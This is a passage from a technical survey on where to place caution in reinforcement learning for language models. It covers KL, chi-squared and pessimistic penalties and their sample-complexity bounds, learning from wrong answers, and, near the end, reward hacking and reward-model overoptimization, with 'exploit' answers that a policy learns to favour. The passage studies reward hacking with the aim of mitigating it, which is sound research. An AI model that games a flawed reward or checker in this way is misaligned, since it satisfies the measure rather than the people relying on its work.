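2. Subtract √(4 log(2M/δ)/N), where N is the answer's number of labels, M is the number of prompt–answer pairs and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails.
3. Put the corrected rewards into the KL-regularized solution.

KL-PCB thus applies caution to the reward and the policy. With δ = 0.05 and β = 0.1, the example gives:

| Answer | Proxy reward | Penalty | Corrected reward | Probability |
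|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.56 | −0.06 | 0.447 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.553 |
| C | 1.0 | 4.38 | −3.38 | 0.000 |

The true reward is 0.611, above the 0.467 from the KL penalty alone. But the smaller margin of 0.5/√N used earlier gave 0.657. The theorem's penalty is almost nine times as large because it has to hold for every answer at once, even if the noise in a single label has a standard deviation of 1. This larger penalty cuts B's lead over A from 0.20 to 0.06.

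Let C* be the largest ratio between an answer's probability under the regularized optimum and its probability under the reference policy, which also produced the data. Ignoring constants and logarithms, Ji and colleagues bound the shortfall by

η · M · C*/n under strong regularization, and

√(M · C*/n) under weak regularization.

The rate changes when η is about √(n/(M · C*)). In the example, M is 3 and C* is 2.1, so at η = 10 the faster rate begins at roughly 640 labels. The example has only 100 labels, so the reward errors are still large compared with β, and the approximation that squares them does not apply.

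Ji and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on either rate by more than logarithmic factors. In their hard problems under strong regularization, many answers have rewards slightly above or below the average. The optimal policy gives all these answers some probability, so each one the learner misjudges makes its policy worse.

The problems that are hard under weak regularization have several equally good answers. Suppose a prompt has thirty equally common answers, ten of which share the highest reward. A policy that always gives the same one of those ten has a coverage ratio of 30. The KL optimum spreads its probability over all ten, so its ratio is about 3 on the same data. This lower ratio makes coverage look better than it is, and the factor M in the bound compensates for that.

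These bounds suit short lists of answers. For larger problems, the original analysis by Zhao and colleagues (2025) replaces M with the complexity of the set of reward functions the learner considers.

### The price of leaving out pessimism

The count penalty reduces the data coverage that the proof requires. For any estimated reward, the shortfall is at most η times the mean squared reward error under a policy that is optimal for some mixture of the true and estimated rewards. That policy may often choose a rare answer if the estimate overrates it. If the penalty keeps every estimate from being too high, the average can be taken over the regularized optimum instead, and the data then need to cover only that policy.

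C's error shows why it matters which policy we average over. The regularized optimum answers C about twice in 100,000 attempts, so averaging the error over it would give a bound of 0.0002. The actual shortfall is 0.26, so this bound fails when the estimate is optimistic. The policy trained on the proxy answers C 30 per cent of the time, and averaging the error over that policy gives a valid but loose bound of 3.

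*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* relies on the KL penalty instead of pessimism. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, a KL-regularized optimum can make any answer at most exp(η) times as likely as it is under the reference policy, so data from the reference policy cover every candidate optimum to within that factor. The shortfall still shrinks as 1/n without a count penalty, but Ji and colleagues list its bound as proportional to η · exp(η).

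At η = 10, exp(η) is about 22,000 and C* is 2.1. Both are terms in bounds, not observed errors. C's ratio cannot exceed 100, and the policy trained on the proxy has a ratio of 30. With 100 labels, η · exp(η)/n is about 2,200, while the actual shortfall is 0.26. In the simulations in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, using the estimates without correction performed about as well as earlier, more elaborate methods.

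The factor in the bound also depends heavily on the penalty strength β. At β = 1 it is only 2.7. At β = 0.001, which some developers of reasoning models use, it is e¹⁰⁰⁰, which makes the bound useless.

Learning without pessimism does carry some risk, however. Liu constructs a problem with one common action, which succeeds three-quarters of the time, and many rare actions, which succeed half the time. The data cover the common action, which is the best one, well but contain only about one trial of each rare action, so the rare actions that happened to succeed look perfect. If β is small enough, a learner without pessimism chooses rare actions at least half the time, and on average it loses at least 9 per cent of the return from a certain success. A pessimistic learner's loss on the same kind of problem approaches zero as the data grow.

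Extra structure can replace the exponential factor with a polynomial one. *Beyond Pessimism* (2026) studies games in which one player's gain is the other's loss, and proves a 1/n rate without pessimism. The factor that depends on η is η + η³, or 1,010 at η = 10. The data must cover not only the equilibrium but also what happens when either player departs from it while the other keeps to it.

### Tasks with many steps

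The exponential factor grows much faster in multi-step tasks. Hao, Jiang and Qiu (2026), in *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization*, analyse Q-learning on tasks of H steps, each with a reward of at most 1. Their bound without pessimism includes exp(ηH(H + 1)), which is about 6 × 10⁴⁷ for ten steps and η = 1.

They remove this factor by subtracting a count-based penalty from each backup and never letting a stored estimate fall. The penalty keeps the estimates below the true values, so errors no longer grow by an exponential factor as they pass from one step to the previous one. The remaining shortfall is proportional to η · M · H⁶ · C*/n, where n is the number of recorded episodes and M now counts state–action pairs.

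A designer could also shrink the exponential factor by setting η near 1/H², which reduces the factor to about 3 for ten steps. But the optimal policy could then raise any action's probability by at most about 10 per cent, so there would be little to learn. Hao and colleagues point out that η changes the objective as well as the amount of data needed, and that the reference policy may already be good enough under a very strong penalty.

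Liu reduces the dependence on the horizon, H = 1/(1 − γ), for discounted tasks. If β is at least 1.4H, a pessimistic algorithm's shortfall is proportional to η · M · H³ · C*/n, and no algorithm can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. With γ = 0.99, β must be at least 140, which keeps the optimal policy within a factor of about 2 of the reference policy in every state. At the sample sizes in Liu's simulations, the bounds were larger than the loss from returning the reference policy. In one set of simulations with a strong penalty, the learner without pessimism did better than both pessimistic versions. Liu leaves open whether pessimism is necessary in that range.

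Liu also bounds how much of the optimum's behaviour appears in the reference policy's own data. When actions have deterministic results and the task has a fixed length, the optimum makes no sequence of actions more than exp(H/β) times as likely as the reference policy does. This limit can fail when transitions are random, because small differences in choices can compound along a lucky path. Liu proves a weaker limit that always holds. At β = 6H, for example, an event that happens 1 per cent of the time under the optimum happens at least 0.006 per cent of the time in the data. The weaker limit is enough to guarantee learning without any other assumption about coverage, though learning may take far more data.

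### A penalty that needs neither pessimism nor coverage

The chi-squared penalty is *strongly convex*, meaning that its curvature never falls below a fixed level as the ratio π/π_ref changes. For strongly convex penalties, Zhao and colleagues (2025) prove a shortfall proportional to η/n using uncorrected reward estimates, and C* does not appear in the bound.

If the learner overrates an answer by e, the chi-squared solution raises that answer's probability by at most about π_ref · e/β, which is proportional to how common the answer already is. Errors on rare answers therefore have small effects, and the shortfall is at most η/2 times the mean squared error on answers from the reference policy, which are the answers in the data. In the example at β = 0.1, this bound is 0.05 and the actual shortfall is 0.038. The KL penalty's shortfall is about seven times as large.

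Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested the prediction on simulated choices and on a task built from handwritten digits. In the simulations, the shortfall fell roughly as 1/n under both penalties. Worse coverage raised the shortfall under the KL penalty but made little difference under the chi-squared penalty once there were enough samples.

A chi-squared penalty may still miss good answers that the data barely contain. The penalty also applies to the comparison policy, so both it and the learned policy stay near the reference. When Huang and colleagues measure χPO by true reward instead, its guarantee again depends on how well the data cover the policy it tries to match.

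### Forward KL

Putting K3 in the loss in effect penalizes the forward KL divergence, which is harder to analyse. Its curvature can be as weak as the smallest reference probability, which is 0.01 for C. The argument for strongly convex penalties would therefore introduce a factor of 100, the same as the all-policy coverage ratio. The argument for KL-PCB also fails, because pessimism no longer guarantees that the regularized optimum can replace the in-between policy.

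Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) give another proof in *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability*. They subtract the same count penalty as KL-PCB, set negative results to zero and then maximize the forward-KL objective. The shortfall is at most proportional to η · M · (C*)²/n. This is the first 1/n rate for this problem; earlier work reached only 1/√n and required broader coverage.

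Their lower bound matches the dependence on η, M and n, but its hard problems use evenly spread data, so it doesn't settle whether the squared coverage factor is necessary. The theorem is also a poor guide to small datasets. With the example's 100 labels and δ = 0.05, every corrected reward is zero or below before the last adjustment, so the algorithm returns the reference policy and earns 0.573.

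### From the regularized objective to true reward

A shortfall of zero in these theorems doesn't mean that the policy earns the highest true reward. With unlimited accurate labels, KL-PCB at β = 0.1 would still earn 0.666 instead of 0.7. For any comparison policy π′, the learned policy's loss in true reward is at most

regularized shortfall + β · KL(π′ ‖ π_ref)

For the policy that always answers B, the second term is 0.094 at β = 0.1, and more data cannot reduce it. To guarantee a smaller loss, the designer also has to lower β. Halving the target loss then requires halving β and, under the 1/n bound, collecting four times as many labels. This agrees with the older result, cited by Zhao and colleagues (2025), that learning to within ε of the best reward takes at least on the order of 1/ε² samples. Steier finds the same 1/ε² dependence in nearly every bound in a survey of the unregularized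 problem, multiplied by factors for coverage, the complexity of the problem and the number of steps.

The analyses of reward labels also assume that each label equals the true reward plus noise that averages to zero, so they do not cover raters who consistently overrate C.

The table leaves out constants and logarithms. Here n counts labels, preference pairs or, for tasks with many steps, recorded episodes. S is the number of prompts, d is the number of features, and C* measures coverage of the policy the method is meant to match, though its exact definition varies. For decoding, the rates assume that the reward model's mean squared error falls as 1/n. The bounds in the first four rows all shrink as 1/√n and need coverage of only one good policy, so these rates alone give little reason to prefer one placement for earning true reward.

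| Placement and method | Data it needs | Bound on the shortfall | What the bound measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward: count penalty, then the highest score | Cover one good policy | √(S · C*/n) | True reward |
| Values: pessimistic value iteration | Cover one good policy | d^(3/2) · H²/√n | True return |
| Policy: χPO with a well-chosen β | Cover one good policy | √(C*/n) | True reward |
| Decoding: InferenceTimePessimism with a well-chosen β | Cover one good policy | √(C*/n) | True reward |
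| Decoding: best-of-N with a well-chosen N | Cover one good policy | (C*/n)^(1/3) | True reward |
| Reward and policy: KL-PCB, strong regularization | Cover the regularized optimum | η · M · C*/n | KL-regularized reward |
| Reward and policy: KL-PCB, weak regularization | Cover the regularized optimum | √(M · C*/n) | KL-regularized reward |
| Policy: KL penalty alone | Come from the reference policy | η · exp(η)/n | KL-regularized reward |
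| Policy: chi-squared penalty alone | Come from the reference policy | η/n | Chi-squared-regularized reward |
| Reward and policy: count penalty with forward KL | Cover the regularized optimum | η · M · (C*)²/n | Forward-KL-regularized reward |
| Values and policy: pessimistic Q-learning with a KL penalty | Cover the regularized optimum | η · M · H⁶ · C*/n | KL-regularized return |

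## How fast each placement learns from negative signals

Guarantees for a fixed dataset do not cover new evidence. Raters, checkers and users keep finding bad answers after training has begun, and the placements differ in how quickly these findings change the system's behaviour. Speed here means the number of samples or updates between a bad outcome and a change in behaviour.

### One correction, four placements

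Suppose an audit finds that answer C in the three-answer example deserves a reward of 0, and the designer replaces its score of 1.0.

Decoding responds first, at the next request. Best-of-100, which used to return C 63 per cent of the time, now almost always returns B, and its true reward rises from 0.256 to 0.700. The model still generates C, though, and selection helps less if training has already made C common. In the KL-regularized policy with β = 0.05, C makes up 91 per cent of samples, so a set of 16 samples contains only C 22 per cent of the time.

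The reward also changes immediately, but behaviour changes only when a decoder or a training run uses the new number. The correction takes longer if the designer averages labels instead of trusting an audit. One label of 0 is enough to put C's average below B's 0.7, but if raters had mistakenly given C fifty top scores, it would take 22 labels of 0. If the reward comes from a reward model, developers also have to retrain the model and check that it now gives low scores to other wordings of C.

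A learner with value estimates needs several bad outcomes before it changes its choice. Suppose it always takes the action with the highest estimate, then moves that estimate a tenth of the way towards the result. C's estimate falls from 1.0 to 0.90, 0.81, 0.73 and 0.66, so the learner switches to B after four trials. Earlier decisions take longer to change. If the learner first chooses between a guaranteed 0.8 and moving on to A, B and C, it keeps moving on for 13 episodes before its estimate for moving on drops below 0.8.

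The maximum in each backup also ignores drops in the estimates of lower-valued actions. If A's estimate fell from 0.5 to 0, the earlier choice's estimate would not change. This suits a learner that will always take the best action, but one that sometimes takes another by mistake will miss the danger. Using the lowest of several critics' estimates makes negative signals spread faster, because one low estimate is enough to lower the target, which then stays low until every critic's estimate is higher.

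A policy stores an adjustable score for each answer and makes the answer's probability proportional to the exponential of that score. One exact policy-gradient update changes C's score in proportion to

π(C) · (r(C) − r̄)

where r̄ is the policy's average reward. With r(C) now 0, the result depends on how far the policy has already moved:

| Policy | P(C) | Average reward after the correction | Change in C's score |
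|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.01 | 0.573 | −0.006 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.467 | −0.14 |
| β = 0.05 | 0.91 | 0.063 | −0.06 |

The policy in the last row needs the correction most but changes less than half as fast as the policy above it. Nearly all its answers are C, so C is barely worse than the policy's average answer. The KL penalty increases the change only to −0.08.

The slowdown gets worse as C becomes more probable. If B and C are the only options and each update has a step size of 1, C's probability takes 11 updates to fall to 0.5 from 0.91, about 80 from 0.99 and about 730 from 0.999. Training on samples is harder still, because 47 per cent of eight-answer groups from the 91 per cent policy contain only C, which leaves no better answer to compare it with.

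These numbers follow from the update rules and would change with the learning rate. They also assume that the system was using C before the audit, but the penalty for scarce labels had already ranked C below B, and pessimistic value iteration had already chosen the certain 0.8. Methods like these have less to correct, but they try C less often, so they would be slow to discover that a neglected answer was good.

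### Giving bad surprises more weight

A designer can speed up a value learner's response to bad news without changing its response to good news in the same way. Q-learning computes a prediction error δ after each step, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the old estimate. Mihatsch and Neuneier (2002), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, change how the learner uses this error. With learning rate α and a setting κ between 0 and 1 for a cautious learner, the update is

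Q ← Q + α · (1 + κ) · δ if δ is negative

Q ← Q + α · (1 − κ) · δ if δ is positive

With κ = 0.5, a bad surprise counts three times as much as a good one of the same size. In the example above, C's estimate would fall below B's after three bad outcomes instead of four. But the learner recovers more slowly from estimates that are too low, and needs 14 good outcomes instead of 7 to close half of the gap.

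Unequal weights also change the final estimate when outcomes vary. Suppose an action pays +1 in 90 per cent of trials and −1 in the rest, for an average of 0.8. With κ = 0.5, the estimate q settles where the upward and downward changes balance:

0.9 · 0.5 · (1 − q) = 0.1 · 1.5 · (q + 1)

The solution is q = 0.5, and more data will not raise it to 0.8. The rule is therefore a form of risk aversion. If an action always gives the same reward, however, the estimate reaches the true value.

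Mihatsch and Neuneier prove that their algorithms converge with probability one under the usual conditions. For Q-learning, these are that the learner keeps trying every action in every state and that its learning rates shrink, but not so fast that it stops learning. *Risk-Sensitive Compact Decision Trees for Autonomous Execution* (2019), which uses the rule to train a trading agent, confirms that the learning-rate conditions are the same as for ordinary Q-learning. *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2013) extends the proof to other functions of the prediction error.

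An alternative is to apply the unequal weights to the reward, but *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2017) lists poor convergence among the drawbacks of transforming rewards. Weighting the prediction error can also amplify a negative signal sooner. A bad move often brings no reward or penalty at first but leads to a poor state. The reward is then 0, so weighting it has no effect, while the prediction error is already negative. This favours putting caution in values rather than rewards, but the argument is theoretical, and we can't tell from it how much time the rule saves in practice.

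### Remembering punishments separately

As κ approaches 1, good surprises stop raising the estimate, and it moves towards the worst outcome the action can produce. *On Avoidance Learning with Partial Observability* (Ameloot, 2016) studies a simpler algorithm of this kind, A-learning. It starts with a list that permits every action in every situation the learner can recognize. If an action leads to a bad signal, or to a situation with no permitted actions, the algorithm permanently deletes the action from the list and restarts the task.

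The list of permitted actions is finite and can only shrink, so it eventually stops changing. If some set of permitted actions always avoids bad signals, A-learning keeps that whole set, because the first of those actions to be deleted would have to lead to a bad signal or a dead end, and by assumption none does. Once the list has stopped changing, every trial from a start that still has permitted actions avoids bad signals.

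Ameloot compares A-learning with Q-learning on a task with two actions. The first always gives a reward of +1, while the second alternates between +5 and −10 every 800 trials, starting with +5. A Q-learner that moves its estimates a quarter of the way towards each new reward ranks the second action below the first after two bad outcomes. But if it keeps trying both actions, its estimate for the second rises again in the next good period, and this cycle never ends. A-learning deletes the second action after one bad outcome.

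A-learning depends on reliable signals. If a checker wrongly rejected B in 1 per cent of uses, A-learning would delete B within 100 uses with probability 0.63, and no later success could restore it.

MaxPain, a method from robotics, retains negative signals without discarding actions. It splits each reward into a positive part and a negative part and learns separate values for them. The positive values use the ordinary maximum in each backup, while the negative values use a minimum. Suppose action B gives a reward of 0.7 and action C gives −1. An ordinary learner passes back only the 0.7. MaxPain also passes back the −1, so earlier decisions take account of the danger. However, the learner may avoid a useful state just because one action there is bad, even if it could easily choose another.

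In the version of MaxPain called softDMP, the two sets of values are combined only when the robot chooses an action. Wang and Uchibe (2026), in *Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning*, connect them earlier. Their method, klDMP, derives a reward-seeking policy and a punishment-avoiding policy, and uses each as the reference in a KL penalty for the other. It also uses these references in the backups, so a collision can lower the reward values of the steps leading to it.

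Wang and Uchibe tested klDMP and softDMP on a simulated wheeled robot in three mazes, with a reward of 5 for reaching the goal and −0.5 for a collision. Over five runs, klDMP learned slightly more slowly at first but had a steadier collision rate. In a simpler grid world, connecting the policies too strongly early on made the reward-seeking policy overconfident, which stopped punishment values from spreading. Wang and Uchibe fixed this by mixing each reference policy with a uniform policy.

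This experiment compares using the same negative signal inside the backup and at action selection. The earlier placement, inside the backup, did not make learning faster. The comparison somewhat favours klDMP, because Wang and Uchibe tuned it for these tasks but took softDMP's settings from previous work.

### Training on wrong answers only

The language model experiments keep caution in the policy and vary how much the model learns from right and wrong answers. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 competition mathematics problems, sampling eight answers to each. A checker gave right answers +1 and wrong answers −1. One version of the model learned only from the right answers and another only from the wrong ones, both without a KL penalty.

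They measured *pass@k*, the percentage of problems for which at least one of k answers is right. The problems in the AIME 2025 contest are harder than those in MATH, the source of the training problems.

| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
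| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| Both, right answers weighted 0.1 | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

Training on wrong answers alone produced most of the gain in single-answer accuracy and kept the model's answers varied. Training on right answers raised test accuracy faster at first, then stalled while the other methods overtook it. The AIME results at pass@256 are less certain than they look, because the gap between 46.7% and 53.3% is only two of the contest's 30 problems.

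The two halves of the signal behave very differently even though their exact gradients are equal. If p is the total probability of right answers, training on right answers raises p and training on wrong answers lowers 1 − p, which is the same change. Giving wrong answers ten times the weight of right ones only rescales the exact objective, whereas unequal weights in a value estimate change the final estimate.

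The differences must come from training on a limited number of samples and from details such as how the algorithm averages over tokens. Reinforcing a sampled right answer makes all other answers less likely, including right answers that the model didn't happen to sample. Many such updates can narrow the model's range of answers. Penalizing a sampled wrong answer makes that answer less likely and all the alternatives more likely.

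*Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) compared training on only right answers or only wrong answers with DAPO, which uses both, and found that the result depended on which of three models was trained. With Qwen2.5-7B-Math, either half improved the training reward, but less than both together. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which already reasoned at length, either half alone reduced the model's ability. With Qwen3-8B-Base, training on right answers taught the model to guess without reasoning, and training on wrong answers made no steady progress.

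Tang and colleagues then used both right and wrong answers and multiplied the advantages of one kind by factors from 0.2 to 5. More weight on right answers made the training reward rise faster but reduced variety. The ratio between the two weights mattered more than their absolute sizes, and weighting right answers half as much as wrong ones gave the best results on held-out problems. Mihatsch and Neuneier's rule has the same ratio at κ = 1/3.

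*Dissecting Long Reasoning Models* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a conflicting result for the same DeepSeek model. Training on wrong answers alone gave an average of 64.7 on four unfamiliar tests, the same as training on both right and wrong answers. The average was 61.3 after training on right answers alone and 59.8 before training.

Differences in procedure may explain the conflict. Mu and colleagues computed ordinary GRPO advantages and then dropped the correct answers. If a fraction p of a group's answers is correct, each wrong answer has an advantage of −√(p/(1 − p)). This is −2.65 when seven of eight answers are correct, −0.38 when one is and 0 when none is. Tang and colleagues followed Zhu and colleagues' method, which gives every wrong answer −1, so their model received much stronger corrections on problems it could not solve than Mu and colleagues' did. The datasets and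 length limits also differed, so this explanation needs a direct test.

### Groups in which every answer is wrong

GRPO learns nothing from a problem when every answer in the group sampled for it is wrong. All the rewards are 0, so the baseline and every advantage are also 0. Feng, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Waste Mistakes*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics with 16 answers per problem. Almost 45 per cent of groups contained no right answer early in training, and about 35 per cent contained none at the end.

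Groups in which every answer is right also have zero advantages. Mu and colleagues sampled eight answers to each problem in two popular training sets and found that only 46.9 per cent of the problems in one, and 27.1 per cent in the other, had both right and wrong answers. For easy problems, they rewarded shorter right answers, which made the model more concise without reducing overall performance. For hard problems, they replaced a wrong answer with a correct solution from elsewhere, but the model still had difficulty learning from it.

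Feng and colleagues use the wrong answers themselves. Their method, LENS, starts from a model that predicts whether an answer is right and assumes that this probability is π(y|x)/D(x), where D(x) measures the problem's difficulty. Fitting that model by maximum likelihood gives each wrong answer the reward

−π(y|x) / (D(x) − π(y|x))

which is lower for answers that the policy considers more likely. In practice, Feng and colleagues use the average probability per token, because long answers would otherwise have probabilities close to zero. For an all-wrong group, they set D to twice the largest of these averages.

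Suppose four wrong answers have average token probabilities of 0.8, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. D is 1.6, and the rewards are −1, −1, −0.6 and −0.33. Subtracting the mean gives advantages of −0.27, −0.27, 0.13 and 0.40. Feng and colleagues then scale these advantages down, because a difference in confidence is weaker evidence than a verified success.

LENS raised single-answer accuracy on MATH from 54.1 to 56.6 per cent with Llama and from 67.1 to 68.6 with the smaller Qwen-2.5-3B, averaged over two runs. The gains were larger on the hardest problems, and training stayed stable for more than 1,000 updates.

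In the example, LENS makes two wrong answers more likely simply because the model was less confident in them. This encourages exploration but does not identify a right answer. LENS also cannot correct a policy that has settled completely on C. If all eight answers in a group are identical, they have the same confidence, and subtracting the mean makes every advantage zero. Zhu and colleagues' method would still lower C's probability, because it gives each copy −1 without comparing it with the others.

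### Checkers that are reliable only when they reject

Many checkers can prove that an answer is wrong but not that it is right. For example, a program can pass its unit tests and still have bugs. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) presents NOPO, a method for this situation that lowers the probability of rejected answers and never directly raises that of accepted ones.

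For each rejected answer y to a prompt x, the loss is

(2/b) · log(1 + (π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))^b)

where the setting b controls how sharply the loss responds to the ratio. With b = 1, the downward push on the logarithm of the answer's probability is 1 if the answer is as common as under the reference policy. It is 0.18 if the answer is a tenth as common, so the method stops pushing once it has made an answer rare. NOPO also multiplies the loss by the fraction of the group that the checker accepts. If the checker rejects everything, the model does not change.

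The table shows how reliable the checkers were on Qwen3-4B's answers and the pass@16 scores after training, all as percentages. Xu, He and colleagues used complete checkers for these measurements but not for training.

| Task and training checker | Rejected answers that were wrong | Accepted answers that were wrong | GRPO | NOPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACO, public tests | 100 | 64.5 | 15.9 | 19.5 |
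| LiveCodeBench, public tests | 100 | 24.0 | 36.2 | 39.6 |
| CodeContests, public tests | 100 | 20.7 | 43.8 | 50.5 |
| ZebraLogic, constraint checks | 100 | 73.0 | 74.4 | 79.4 |
| OlympiadBench, a language model | 95.8 | 46.3 | 74.4 | 75.3 |

NOPO's gain on OlympiadBench was small, probably because the language model checking its answers caught only 12.5 per cent of the wrong ones, which left NOPO little to learn from.

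NOPO does worse than GRPO when the model has only one attempt. On CodeContests, its pass@1 was 26.9 per cent, compared with 37.2 for GRPO and 25.0 before training. With 512 attempts, NOPO reached 67.0 per cent, the untrained model 51.1 and GRPO 48.5. On LiveCodeBench, NOPO's pass@1 was slightly below the untrained model's. NOPO is therefore a slow way to improve the first answer, even though its signals are cleaner.

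The high scores with many attempts are also hard to use in the situation NOPO was designed for. Pass@512 counts a problem as solved if any of 512 answers is right, but someone still has to find the right one, and a checker that wrongly accepts many answers cannot reliably identify it.

Xu, He and colleagues found that their method worked better than versions that penalized wrong answers equally in every group. Feng and colleagues did gain from using groups in which every answer was wrong, but the two results may be compatible because the methods use those groups differently. Feng and colleagues' method, LENS, makes some answers more likely and others less likely, which gives the policy a direction to move in, while an equal penalty only moves it away from every answer it sampled. Neither study tested the other's method.

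### Where the lost probability goes

Lowering one answer's probability has to raise others. Zhu and colleagues show that when training penalizes a sampled token, the score of every other token rises in proportion to its current probability. They regard this as an advantage because a capable model's next most likely token is often sensible. The penalized token's score changes in proportion to π(1 − π), where π is the token's probability. This factor is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 and 0.0099 at 0.99. The penalty therefore has little effect on tokens the model is very confident in, which preserves ordinary grammar in wrong answers but also preserves confident mistakes.

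The next most likely answer can also be bad. Suppose a model gives exploit C a probability of 0.7, exploit D 0.2 and the good answer B 0.1. If each answer is a single token, one penalty on C with step size 1 lowers its probability by 0.073, of which D gains 0.054 and B 0.019. If the checker doesn't recognize D as a mistake, the correction mostly replaces one exploit with another.

Tang and colleagues observed a more severe failure when they trained Qwen3-8B-Base only on wrong answers. Each penalty moved probability away from likely tokens, and the model eventually produced irrelevant tokens and garbled text. Zhu and colleagues also found that performance declined after hundreds of updates on wrong answers alone. Keeping right answers at a tenth of their usual weight prevented the decline, apparently because probability taken from wrong answers could then shift toward right ones.

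Tang and colleagues' method, A3PO, puts extra weight on the likely tokens in wrong answers, where the ordinary update is weakest, and on the unlikely tokens in right answers. On Qwen3-8B-Base, it averaged 48.7 on five reasoning tests, compared with 44.1 for DAPO and 45.3 for Zhu and colleagues' weighted method. The extra weights have to fade during training because performance collapsed when they were kept for too long.

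Decoding redistributes probability more predictably than a policy update does. In the example with D, the policy update raises D from 2 to 2.15 times as likely as B, while a decoder that rejects C and draws again keeps the ratio at exactly 2. The decoder still returns D two-thirds of the time until someone discovers that D is also wrong.

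## Which placement holds up under reward hacking

A system can respond to a negative signal only after someone has found the mistake. Until then, it depends on caution against errors that nobody has noticed. Most studies compare one remedy with ordinary training, which doesn't show where caution works best. A few compare several remedies on the same flawed reward, and which one works best depends partly on what is wrong with that reward.

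### Best-of-N and reinforcement learning

To measure reward hacking, researchers need to know the true reward, but paying people to rate every answer is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the raters with a *gold* reward model. They trained proxy reward models on its labels, optimized against them with best-of-N and with reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

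They fitted a curve to the gain in true reward for each method. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the curves are

best-of-N: d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: d · (a − b · log d)

where each method has its own constants a and b. Both curves rise and then fall. Best-of-N peaks at d = a/(2b) and has lost its whole gain at twice that distance. Reinforcement learning loses its gain at 2.7 times the distance of its peak.

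Reinforcement learning improved the true reward more slowly per unit of KL divergence than best-of-N did, and it also overoptimized more slowly. But the relationship between proxy score and gold score was similar for the two methods, so best-of-N was not clearly safer. Best-of-N is safer in the three-answer example because it ignores the size of C's lead. When both methods have an expected proxy reward of 0.745, best-of-16 gets a true reward of 0.596 and the KL-regularized solution gets 0.497.

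Comparing placements at equal KL divergence can therefore mislead. Best-of-1,000 sampling has a divergence of at most 5.9, while some policies trained by reinforcement learning reach their best true reward at a divergence near 100. Best-of-n sampling would need about e¹⁰¹ samples to reach that divergence. Comparing methods at equal proxy reward avoids this problem.

Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning let the policy reach a higher proxy score at a given divergence, but did not measurably improve the gold score at that divergence. Stopping training at the right point could have worked about as well in that experiment. Larger policies gained less from optimization than smaller ones, but overoptimized by similar amounts.

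Training directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model, doesn't prevent the decline either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements as the measure of true reward and found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits these methods.

### Errors where labels are scarce

A gold reward model has no human biases to pass on. A proxy trained on its labels usually goes wrong because it had too few labels or had to extrapolate beyond them, as with answer C.

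One remedy for such errors, gradient regularization, changes the policy's training without tying the policy to a reference. Its premise is that hacked rewards are often sharp peaks, where a small change to the answer loses the high score. If true quality changes gradually, two similar answers cannot deserve very different scores, so at least one of the scores must be wrong. The method penalizes the squared size of the training gradient, which steers the policy towards flatter regions:

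1. Sample a batch of answers and compute the gradient g of the training loss.
2. Move the weights a small distance ε along g and compute a new gradient g′ from the same answers.
3. Return to the original weights and update them with g + γ · (g′ − g)/ε, where γ sets the strength of the penalty.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* supports the premise with a proof. Let P be the probability that two sampled answers lie within distance δ of each other but have proxy scores more than K apart. If the true reward changes by at most L per unit of distance, and K is greater than Lδ, the proxy's extra loss in predicting preferences is at least

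2 · (σ(K) − σ(Lδ))² · P

where σ is the logistic function. The full argument, which links this to flat regions, assumes continuous actions, so it does not carry over directly to text. The three-answer example can't show the effect, because it has no measure of similarity between answers and the gradient vanishes once a policy settles on any answer, including C.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models to follow instructions from AlpacaFarm, a public benchmark. GPT-4.1 Nano both labelled the preference data and judged the results against reference answers. The table shows win rates in per cent for models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters.

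| Training | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.8 | 20.6 | 26.3 |
| No penalty | 12.8 | 21.7 | 44.2 |
| KL penalty | 16.9 | 27.6 | 52.8 |
| KL penalty with reference resets | 17.4 | 27.1 | 49.2 |
| Gradient regularization | 18.5 | 29.2 | 59.2 |

Resets periodically replace the reference with the current policy. On summarization with a one-billion-parameter Pythia model, they raised the win rate from 62.2 per cent under a fixed KL penalty to 78.1 per cent. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, the two methods were level, at 82.0 and 82.5 per cent.

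The researchers also repeated the whole 1.5-billion-parameter AlpacaFarm experiment with three reward models of different accuracy. Gradient regularization had a clear lead when the reward model was weak, but resets were slightly ahead with the most accurate one. This fits the idea that a policy gains from moving further when the reward is reliable, though three reward models are too few to establish a pattern.

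### Advantages that could change sign

Another method is to look for unreliable scores within each GRPO group. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) ask how much the reward model would have to change to reverse the sign of each answer's advantage. An advantage with the wrong sign can make training reinforce a bad answer.

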